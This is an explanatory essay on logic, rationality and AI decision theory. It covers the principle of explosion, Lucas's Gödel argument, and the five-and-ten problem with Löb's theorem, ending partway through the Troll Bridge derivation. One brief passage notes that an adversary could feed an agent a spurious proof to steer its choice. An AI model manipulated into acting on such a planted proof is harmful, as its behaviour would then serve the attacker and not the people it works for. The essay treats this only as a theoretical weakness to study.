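# Would a purely logical AI defeat itself, and should machines be expected to act irrationally?

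## What it means for a machine to be logical, rational or irrational

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as answering questions, proving theorems and making plans. Two popular beliefs about such machines conflict. One is that an AI reasons by strict logic and that this is a weakness, because a paradox or a badly worded order will make it freeze, contradict itself or do something absurd. The other is that a capable AI is perfectly rational and only takes steps that serve its aims. These beliefs raise the questions of whether strict reasoning would make an AI defeat itself and whether people should expect machines to act irrationally.

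Answering either question requires definitions of "logical" and "rational". In everyday speech, the two words refer to at least three properties: drawing conclusions that follow from their premises, holding beliefs that are consistent with each other, and choosing actions that serve one's goals. A machine can have any of these properties and lack the others, so having one is little evidence that it has the rest.

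### Valid inference, consistent beliefs and instrumental rationality

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises. In one of the article's examples, every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel in time, so every toaster can travel in time. Philosophers call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so perfect inference alone does not guarantee soundness.

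Validity also leaves open what to believe. Someone who accepts both premises about toasters and then sees where they lead can conclude that toasters travel in time or, more sensibly, give up a premise. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which removes old beliefs as well as adding new ones, whereas a proof only traces what follows from what. This somewhat weakens the picture of an AI driven by logic to a mad conclusion, since logic shows that the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but not which of them to reject.

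A set of statements is logically consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A machine's "beliefs" here are the statements it stores and uses as premises or, if it stores none, the statements that its answers and actions imply. A machine's choice is instrumentally rational if it serves the machine's goals, given its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends.

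Small examples are enough to distinguish the three. Suppose a warehouse program stores three statements: every parcel from Leeds arrives on a Monday; parcel 7 is from Leeds; parcel 7 did not arrive on a Monday. From the first two, it validly infers that parcel 7 arrived on a Monday, even though this contradicts the third and the stored statements are therefore inconsistent.

Conversely, an argument can be invalid even when its statements are consistent and true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a bad argument that can look good: every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican; therefore, he is a pope. All three statements were true in his lifetime, but the same form of argument would also imply that any gardener who lives there is a pope.

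A reasoner can get both of these right and still act badly. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way mentions a person who decides to give up smoking but does nothing to quit. Her beliefs may be consistent and her inferences about cigarettes correct, yet she keeps buying them.

A person can also act sensibly while holding inconsistent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes an author who has carefully researched every claim in a book and believes each one, but also has excellent grounds for thinking that at least one is wrong. Those beliefs cannot all be true. This is called the preface paradox because authors often acknowledge in the preface that their books may contain errors. An author who publishes the book and invites corrections probably serves readers better than one who withdraws it or claims to be infallible in order to be consistent.

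### Expected utility, and what it leaves open

Most choices have uncertain results, so instrumental rationality needs some way of weighing them. The usual one is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, while conceding that typical people do not conform to it. It applies to agents, meaning systems that take in information and choose actions. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how strongly an agent prefers it. To get the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

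EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o is each possible outcome in turn, P(o if A) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. Under the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, uses an example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A lottery ticket pays 20,000 ducats with probability one half and otherwise nothing, so its average payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli argued that whether its owner should swap it for a sure payment of 9,000 can depend on how rich the owner is, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is the square root of a person's total wealth in ducats.

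| Owner's other wealth | Sure payment of 9,000 | Keeping the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √9,000 = 94.9 | 0.5 × √20,000 + 0.5 × √0 = 70.7 |
| 1,000,000 ducats | √1,009,000 = 1,004.5 | 0.5 × √1,020,000 + 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 1,005.0 |

The poor owner is right to take the payment, and the rich one is right to keep the ticket. An onlooker who counted only ducats would think the poor man was wrong to give up 1,000 of them on average, but the onlooker would be using the wrong utility function. Anyone who calls a machine's choice irrational risks judging it by the wrong utility function too.

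Knowing the order of an agent's preferences isn't enough either. In an example from the same entry, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry without an umbrella is worth 10, being dry with one 5 and being wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

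The calculation never examines the goal. It starts from a utility function, which can reward money, the welfare of strangers or something monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* accordingly describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. One example in the literature is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that a certain button will do it. If he presses the button, his intentions and beliefs cohere perfectly. Preferences that satisfy the axioms behind expected utility theory are called *coherent preferences*, whether or not the things preferred are good.

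Many people will still want to call the madman irrational, and philosophers have a sense of the word that fits. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, distinguish structural rationality, which is whether someone's attitudes cohere with one another, from substantive rationality, which is whether someone responds to the reasons there are. Betting one's life savings on a horse may involve no incoherence and still be foolish. Some philosophers deny that substantive rationality deserves the name. For machines, this means that "it would be irrational to want that" and "it would be irrational to do that, given what it wants" are separate claims, and expected utility theory can support only the second.

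### Programs that derive conclusions and models that learn from data

One kind of program fits the image of the strictly logical machine fairly well. It starts from explicit statements, called axioms, and applies fixed rules to derive further statements. Given "all birds have feathers" and "robins are birds", it derives "robins have feathers", and its user can print the whole chain of steps. If the rules are right and the code has no bugs, every step is valid, but the axioms may still be false or contradict one another. The program also does nothing with its conclusions until a designer adds a goal and a way of getting from conclusions to actions. Every statement implies endlessly many useless ones, and a machine with limited time and memory should ignore nearly all of them, so the designer must also decide which conclusions are worth deriving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives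 the example that "I am wearing blue socks" implies "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly".

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text and usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. The model contains no list of axioms that a user could read and no rule that blocks invalid steps. It can write a correct proof, and a developer can connect it to a program that checks proofs, but it can also answer without proving anything. Whatever grasp of logic it has comes from data.

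So "purely logical" is a poor description of how a language model works, though it might still describe how the best ones answer. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested this by giving 14 language models 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asking whether each conclusion followed. Logic and plausibility agree in some of the syllogisms and conflict in others. For example, "all mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid but has a false conclusion, while "all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid but has a true one. The researchers wrote 40 of the syllogisms by hand and made three variants of each, one with the premises swapped, one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and one with both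 changes.

Twelve of the 14 models did better on items where logic and plausibility agreed, and the average gap across the models was about 11 percentage points. The strongest models had gaps under 2 points and the weakest up to 46.9. Some of the gap in the weaker models may come from a tendency to answer "incorrect" rather than a bias toward plausible conclusions. Nonsense conclusions count as implausible, and the paper's totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that ignored the content and answered "incorrect" to every item would therefore show a gap of 52 points.

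Poddar and colleagues lean against the "poor description" verdict, because the perfect scores of some models make them wonder whether language models are turning into formal reasoners. On short syllogisms that may well be right, and newer models have presumably not got worse at them. But a high score shows only that a model can do the task, and the same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the models use a proof procedure to do it. When the researchers put four worked examples before the question, average accuracy was 3.57 points lower than when they gave none. The arguments were the same in both cases, so a program that derives conclusions from axioms would have returned the same verdicts.

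### Four kinds of irrationality

If language models are not strict reasoners by design, we have to observe them to find out how they might be irrational. The four relevant failures are inconsistent beliefs, inconsistent preferences, failure to act on one's own goals, and random error.

Inconsistent beliefs are the most familiar case. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. But not every inconsistent set of beliefs is irrational. The author with the honest preface is one exception, and an inconsistency that takes an enormous proof to uncover is plausibly another. Harman adds that a person who discovers a contradiction but lacks the time or ability to repair it should sometimes live with it and try to isolate it.

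Preferences can conflict too. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. He can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because one lump would need a higher number than two, two a higher number than three, and three a higher number than one.

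If a person means to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to, she is failing to act on her own goal. This failure is harder to establish than it looks because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she must believe both that the means is necessary and that she must intend it now. A new doctoral student who has not formed an intention to file the final paperwork is not being irrational, because she can form it when the time comes. With a machine, it is also hard to establish what the goal is. An AI system that leaves an obvious step undone may be failing its goal, may lack the information that the step is necessary, or may be pursuing something other than what its makers intended.

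Kiesewetter and Worsnip's inventory doesn't include random error, because their examples are mostly of attitudes that clash with one another, whereas a random error is a difference between one attempt and the next. Random error still defeats goals, and language models can make such errors whenever the temperature is above zero. Poddar and colleagues dealt with this by giving a model the same syllogism up to ten times, stopping after five if the answers all agreed, and taking the majority answer. This corrects the errors of a model that is right seven times out of ten, but not those of a model that makes the same mistake every time.

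## The computer defeated by a contradiction

In the 1967 *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd", androids hold a starship's crew captive. Captain Kirk tells Norman, the android that coordinates the others, that everything the conman Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then tells Norman, "I am lying." If that is true, it is a lie and so false, and if it is false, he is telling the truth. Norman cannot resolve this and breaks down. In Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot that must not harm people collapses when a psychologist convinces it that two of her colleagues will be hurt whether it answers their question or keeps silent. The robot faces a choice with no permitted option, which is not quite a contradiction between statements, but both stories fit the popular belief that a logical machine cannot survive a contradiction.

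### Why anything follows from a contradiction

The belief has a basis in classical logic, the standard system in textbooks and in most of mathematics, where a contradiction implies every statement. The warehouse program from the previous section, with its contradiction about parcel 7, can illustrate this. Let A be "parcel 7 arrived on a Monday" and let B be "the warehouse is on fire".

1. A
2. A or B
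3. Not A
4. Therefore B

Line 1 is what the program inferred. Line 2 follows from it because an "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its parts is true, so anyone who accepts A can attach any other statement to it with "or". Line 3 is the stored record. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 because at least one of A and B is true and A is not, so B must be true.

These steps would prove any statement B, including that the warehouse is not on fire. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. It fits the definition of validity because contradictory premises can never all be true.

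But the proof only shows which inferences classical logic permits. A program draws the inferences it is programmed to draw, and few programmers would make one attach arbitrary statements to its records with "or", since it would never finish. An ordinary database that holds both A and not A will return "yes" or "no" about parcel 7 depending on which record it reads. One of those answers is wrong, but the contradiction does not cause the program to report a fire.

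Some theorem-proving programs are more vulnerable to contradictions. To test whether B follows from the stored statements, they add "not B" and search for a contradiction. If the stored statements already contradict each other, the search may find that contradiction and report that B follows, whatever B is. The answer is then worthless, which is a serious fault, but the program doesn't collapse as Norman does.

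The nearest real equivalent to Norman is a program that tries to compute whether Mudd's sentence is true by switching between "true" and "false" until the answer settles. It would run forever. Endless loops are a common bug, and programmers deal with them by setting a time limit. A language model would not get stuck this way, because it does the same arithmetic for each word fragment whether or not the text contains a paradox.

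### Keeping a contradiction from spreading

Programs that reason at length from large stores of statements need some protection from contradictions, and engineers and logicians have developed several kinds. Jon Doyle described one, the truth maintenance system, in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, written in 1978 and published the next year. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes Doyle's system as an independent module that maintained beliefs for a general problem-solving program. The problem solver makes the inferences, and the module records which beliefs rest on which others. Suppose the warehouse program assumes that parcel 7 is from Leeds because of a smudged label. When the contradiction about Monday appears, the module traces both sides back to their assumptions. It then withdraws one assumption, perhaps the one about Leeds, along with every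 conclusion that depended on it. If someone later confirms the label, the module can restore them.

As in Harman's account of belief revision, logic doesn't determine which assumption to withdraw, so the designer has to supply an order of preference. The module may still withdraw a true assumption and keep a false one.

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in a logical language, divides its statements into contexts called microtheories. One context can contain the statement that there are no vampires, and another, for Bram Stoker's novel, the statement that Dracula is a vampire. Each context should be consistent, but the whole collection need not be. To answer a question, the program uses the relevant context and the more general ones connected to it, so the two statements about vampires never appear in the same derivation. Deciding where each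 statement belongs takes work, and a contradiction inside a single context can still cause trouble.

A more radical answer is to change the logic. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply everything. Most of the well-known ones reject the step to line 4. They allow a statement to be both true and false. If A is both, then "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not A" is true because A is false, but B may be only false. The step can then lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so it is invalid. A few systems reject the step to line 2 instead.

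Giving up line 4 is a serious loss, because people use that step constantly. A clerk who knows that a parcel is in the van or in the depot, and finds that it is not in the van, looks in the depot. These logics no longer guarantee that inference, though a reasoner can still use it where there is no sign of a contradiction. Classical logic also treats "if A then B" as equivalent to "not A or B", so inferring B from A and "if A then B" is a version of the same step. A paraconsistent logician who wants to keep this use of "if" needs a different account of what "if" means.

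### Wittgenstein, Turing and the falling bridge

In 1939, Alan Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, and the two argued about how much a contradiction matters in practice. The published text, *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*, is based on notes by four other listeners, so its wording may not be exact.

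Wittgenstein thought it strange that the liar paradox had puzzled anyone. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he is not, which implies that he is, and so on. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, quotes Wittgenstein's response, "Well, so what?" Turing said that a contradiction usually means one has done something wrong, and that this one is puzzling because nobody can find the mistake. Wittgenstein replied that there was no mistake, and that anyone worried about the consequences could make it a rule to draw no conclusions from a contradiction.

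Turing objected that dropping the rule that anything follows from a contradiction would not prevent the damage. The four-line derivation shows why he was right, since it uses only ordinary rules about "or" and never that rule. Paraconsistent logics are the usual reply, and Wittgenstein more or less foresaw them. *"Hidden" contradictions*, a 2013 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes his prediction that mathematicians would one day study calculi containing contradictions and be proud of it.

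Turing also worried that a bridge might fall down because the system of calculation that clerks used to design it contained an undiscovered contradiction. His example was the logic from which Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic, and in which Bertrand Russell then found a contradiction. Turing said that a person who learned to multiply in Frege's system could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong product. Wittgenstein answered that a bridge falls because the engineers have the physics wrong or because someone has miscalculated. He thought a contradiction was no more likely to cause trouble than anything else.

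The philosopher Charles Chihara, who sides with Turing, thinks Wittgenstein overlooked the possibility that the engineers have good data and follow every rule correctly, but the rules are unsound. Checking the data and the physics again would not reveal the problem. Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein by pointing out that engineers who have adopted a suitable paraconsistent logic break a rule if they derive an arbitrary result from a contradiction, so a careful check would find the mistake. He adds that if a system yields both F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) and its denial, the denial does harm because it is false, not because it contradicts another result.

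Matthíasson seems right that wrong numbers bring bridges down. But his point about broken rules doesn't help Turing's clerks, who used Frege's rules and may have broken none of them. A contradiction is also an unusually useful warning, since it proves, before anyone has measured any steel, that a system can produce a falsehood. Still, people had multiplied successfully for centuries before Russell found his paradox, and its discovery did not make their results wrong. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) argues that Wittgenstein was examining what Turing's claim meant, not denying that such disasters would occur.

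Turing's worry is more serious for modern software. The mailing-list post claims that inconsistencies are pervasive in large software systems and regularly cause failures of this kind. That is one person's assertion, but there are clear cases. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one piece of software supplied thruster data in imperial units and another read them as metric. The programs' conflicting assumptions did not freeze any computer, and the programs kept running and produced wrong numbers.

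### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that even a consistent machine cannot match a human mind. His argument relies on a theorem about formal systems of axioms and rules, published by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of this kind that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts the formula. So a consistent system cannot prove the formula, which is therefore true.

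Lucas reasoned that any machine corresponds to a formal system, because it has a definite number of parts and kinds of operation. The statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system. So every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a formula it cannot prove, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true. An engineer can add the formula as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine will have another formula it cannot prove.

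Turing (1950) had answered an argument of this kind eleven years earlier. He accepted that any particular machine has limits but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine gets wrong does not show superiority over all machines. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He argued that if a mind can do even one trivial thing that a given machine cannot, that machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

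The argument is weakest where it assumes that the machine is consistent. A person can be sure that the formula is true only by being sure that the machine is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas concedes that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency, and relies instead on informal reasons for believing in it. Those reasons may be enough for a simple machine that a mathematician can inspect, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that a machine complicated enough to be a serious model of a human mind is consistent. Without that knowledge, the person knows only that the formula is true if the machine is consistent, which the machine can also prove.

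The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that philosophers have raised many objections to the argument. An early reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compares the argument to a logical conjuring trick but does not claim that minds are machines.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas answered with the principle of explosion, by which an inconsistent system can prove everything. He argued that people are not willing to say just anything, and that they withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He wrote that their inconsistencies are mistakes rather than "set policies". He also considered a machine with a stop-rule, such as rejecting the longer proof whenever it has proved both a statement and its denial.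 He thought this irrational, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another merely to avoid an awkward result.

That is a fair criticism of a crude stop-rule, but it does not apply to truth maintenance, which keeps the rules of inference and withdraws an assumption, much as Lucas says people do. Lucas held that a self-correcting machine would still have an unprovable formula. Even if he is right, the machine need not behave badly, because it can design a bridge or play chess without being able to prove one peculiar formula about itself.

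### Illogical conclusions from logical parts

Lucas's account of machines also leaves out most of the ways they go wrong. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which it outputs a false statement. A machine can work exactly as designed and still type "0 = 1" repeatedly. More realistically, a machine that generalises from past observations will sometimes reach a false conclusion even when all its parts work, because its method is fallible.

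Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, makes a similar point in *Must Machines Be Logical?*. He recalls that Edgar Allan Poe declared a famous chess-playing machine a fraud because it did not always win. Poe argued that a real machine would be perfectly logical and so would never make a mistake. He was right about the fraud, since a human player was hiding inside, but his reasoning was bad. According to Minsky, people confuse how a machine works inside with how it will behave. A programmer can use precise, logical instructions to describe illogical reasoning. Language models, for example, run on chips that carry out their arithmetic as designed, yet the weaker models in Poddar and colleagues' experiment misjudged many simple syllogisms.

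Minsky also doubts that people often use logic to solve problems. He thinks they mostly find ideas by other means and use logic afterwards to check them, tidy them up and persuade others. A person or a machine can use logic to reject an invalid conclusion, but not to decide which ideas to try.

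## The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent must take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It cares only about money and knows its own source code. Under some natural designs, it proves that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and it takes the five. Its premises are true and its inferences are valid, so there is no contradiction to alert an engineer that something needs fixing.

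*5-and-10*, an entry in a forum wiki, gives an informal version. Suppose the agent knows that it always chooses whatever brings more money. It could then reason that if it chose the five, the five would have to be worth more than the ten, so it should choose the five. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a forum post about updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposed theory of rational choice, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that valid proofs of this kind can mislead a formal agent, though most people would dismiss the informal argument as a trick.

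### An agent that searches for proofs

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives a precise version of the problem. The paper is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Most theories of choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons from outside and sees what each one does. But when a program runs inside the world it acts on, its choice is also a fact about that world, and the program may be able to work out that fact in advance.

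Their example consists of two short programs. The universe, U, pays whatever the agent takes: 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent, A, spends a fixed time searching for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

(if A = 5, then U = x) and (if A = 10, then U = y)

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

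If its search for a proof is long enough, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because the design looks cautious and no proof that the five pays more seems possible. The agent takes the five only if it finds such a proof, and otherwise it takes the ten.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can handle whole-number arithmetic, such as the standard one, Peano arithmetic. Logicians can code statements and proofs as numbers, which lets such a system express claims about what it can itself prove. Let □P mean "P is provable in the system". Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with an arrow for "implies":

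□(□P → P) → □P

Löb showed that even a reliable system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the statements P that it can prove anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that when P is a contradiction, this statement amounts to saying that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second theorem.

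The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove □P → P.

1. Assume that S is provable. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then P", because S is equivalent to that.
2. The system can also prove that S is provable, because it can check the proof of S.
3. Putting these together, it can prove P. So P is provable and, by the supposition, true.
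4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if S is provable, then P. But that is equivalent to S, and the system can carry out the same reasoning, so S is provable.
5. S is provable, and if S is provable, then P. Therefore P.

### How the agent proves that the ten is worth nothing

Let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". The agent can reason about its own code as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
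2. The agent's search then finds a proof that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The universe pays what the agent takes, so U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so "A = 10" is false. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after "then". So the second half of P is true.
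5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. They make a small slip at step 4, where they write that the false condition implies a payment of 5. The derivation needs a payment of 0, which follows equally well.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post that writes out a similar derivation line by line, questions the use of Löb's theorem. That step does need care, because the theorem concerns proofs of any length, while the agent stops searching after a fixed time. Step 2 therefore holds only if the proof is short enough to find. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states and uses a version of the theorem for limited searches. That version guarantees a proof within the limit once the limit is large enough,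 so the agent goes wrong only when it has plenty of time.

Oddly, P is true. The agent can also prove "if A = 10, then U = 10" directly from the universe's code, but its program acts on the useless statement, "if A = 10, then U = 0". The two statements do not contradict each other, because together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten.

The designer wanted to know what would happen if the agent took the ten, which is a counterfactual question when the agent does not take it. The agent proves something much weaker, that either it does not take the ten or it gets nothing. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* traces the bug to using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. That seems right, and it means the fault is in the agent's design rather than in logic.

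Löb's theorem can also lead to good results, through reasoning as circular as the five-and-ten agent's. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, a proof that both will cooperate would make them do so. By Löb's theorem, that proof therefore exists, and both cooperate.

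The agent needs a counterfactual "if", but a designer still has to work out how to write one. For an agent that knows its own code, "I take the ten" may be as impossible as a false sum, and it is unclear what would follow if a false sum were true. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that there was no satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

People can reason absurdly about this choice and still take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows she will take the ten and asks herself what would happen if she took the five. She might reach an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because it concerns the note she should refuse anyway. The formal agent goes wrong because its absurd answer is about the ten, which it should take.

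### Stopping the agent from knowing its choice

One repair is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves first. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose again that P is provable. P includes "if A = 10, then U = 0", and the universe's code gives "if A = 10, then U = 10". From these the agent can prove that it will not take the ten. The chicken rule then makes it take the ten and receive 10, which makes P false. So the argument fails at step 2, because finding a proof of P no longer leads the agent to take the five. The agent must search slightly further for proofs about its actions than for proofs about payoffs, or it could find a proof of P without finding the proof that it will not take the ten.

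*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which lists weaknesses that advanced AI might have, recommends the same willingness to act against a proof about one's own action. It adds that an adversary could supply the spurious proof. An agent that found the proof valid would then act on it.

Under this rule, an agent that proved it would not jump off a roof would jump. As long as its logic is consistent, it never finds such a proof, because it would then jump and make the proof's conclusion false. The agent avoids spurious proofs because it can never prove what it will do. But it also cannot prove that its logic is consistent, which causes trouble later.

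### Searching in a different order

The original agent needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent with no default, which looks for any proof that gives a payoff for each note and then takes the note with the higher payoff. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proof that each note pays its face value is very short.

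However, spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the world gets harder to predict. Suppose someone replaces the universe's simple rule with a long calculation that provably pays the same amounts. The genuine proof must now work through the calculation, but the spurious one can skip it, so the agent may find the spurious one first. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* concludes that a spurious proof is more likely to come first in the real world, which is much harder to predict than a two-line program.

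A strict limit on the length of proofs has a different weakness. The original agent takes the ten if it has too little time to find the spurious proof, but only because taking the ten is its default. If its default were to take nothing, it would take nothing. The limit also rules out long but legitimate proofs.

Searching in order of payoff works better. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that it can prove leads there. It takes the first such action it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with ten dollars, proves that taking the ten leads to ten dollars, and stops. The order also works as a kind of chicken rule. If the program could prove that it would not take the ten, it could also prove that taking the ten leads to any outcome, including the best one, so it would have a proof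 in favour of taking it.

This protection depends on finding every proof that exists. Soares and Fallenstein's program needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search would ever succeed. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so it could miss the proof for the best outcome and settle for a worse one. Soares and Fallenstein call the approach unsatisfactory.

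### Replacing proof with probability

Perhaps the mistake is to demand proof at all. An agent that calculates expected utility needs the probability of each outcome if it takes a given action, which it usually gets by dividing:

P(outcome if action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. The agent then has no estimate of what taking the ten would pay.

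A little uncertainty gives the formula a value, but that value may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it therefore assumes its circuits are damaged, expects bad results and goes left. The right path may be perfectly good, and this assumption may be the agent's only reason for avoiding it.

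Another approach is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it cannot predict. Over many rounds, it would see that taking the ten gets it ten dollars. Random trials can still mislead, because doing something once by surprise may have different results from doing it regularly. For example, a security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, but nobody would employ a guard who was known to steal.

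A more ambitious proposal gives probabilities to logical statements themselves. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a program that does this for every statement in a formal language, including statements about long calculations and about the program's own probabilities. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), compares the program's beliefs to market prices. Each statement is a share worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

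The program is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. Only strategies that a computer can calculate reasonably fast count. If the prices ignored a simple pattern, a trader could keep profiting from it, so the program has to learn the pattern. For example, it can learn to give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about one tenth before it has calculated that digit. It can also form accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without running into the liar paradox.

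An agent could use these prices to choose between the notes. But a bet on what happens if the agent takes the ten is settled only if it takes the ten. If the agent starts with a low estimate for the ten and always takes the five, no trader can profit by correcting the estimate, so the mistake can last. In such a simple world, a designer could solve this by making the agent certain of everything it has proved, since "if A = 10, then U = 10" is easy to prove. This solution does not help when payoffs are too hard to prove, which is when an agent most needs probabilities, and it also creates a new problem.

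### Troll Bridge

Demski presents this problem in the post *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0.

In the probabilistic version, the agent uses a form of the chicken rule. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and it stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it chooses the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

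1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Expected utility will not make it cross.
3. So if it crosses, it must be because of the chicken rule. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the result is −10.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
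5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

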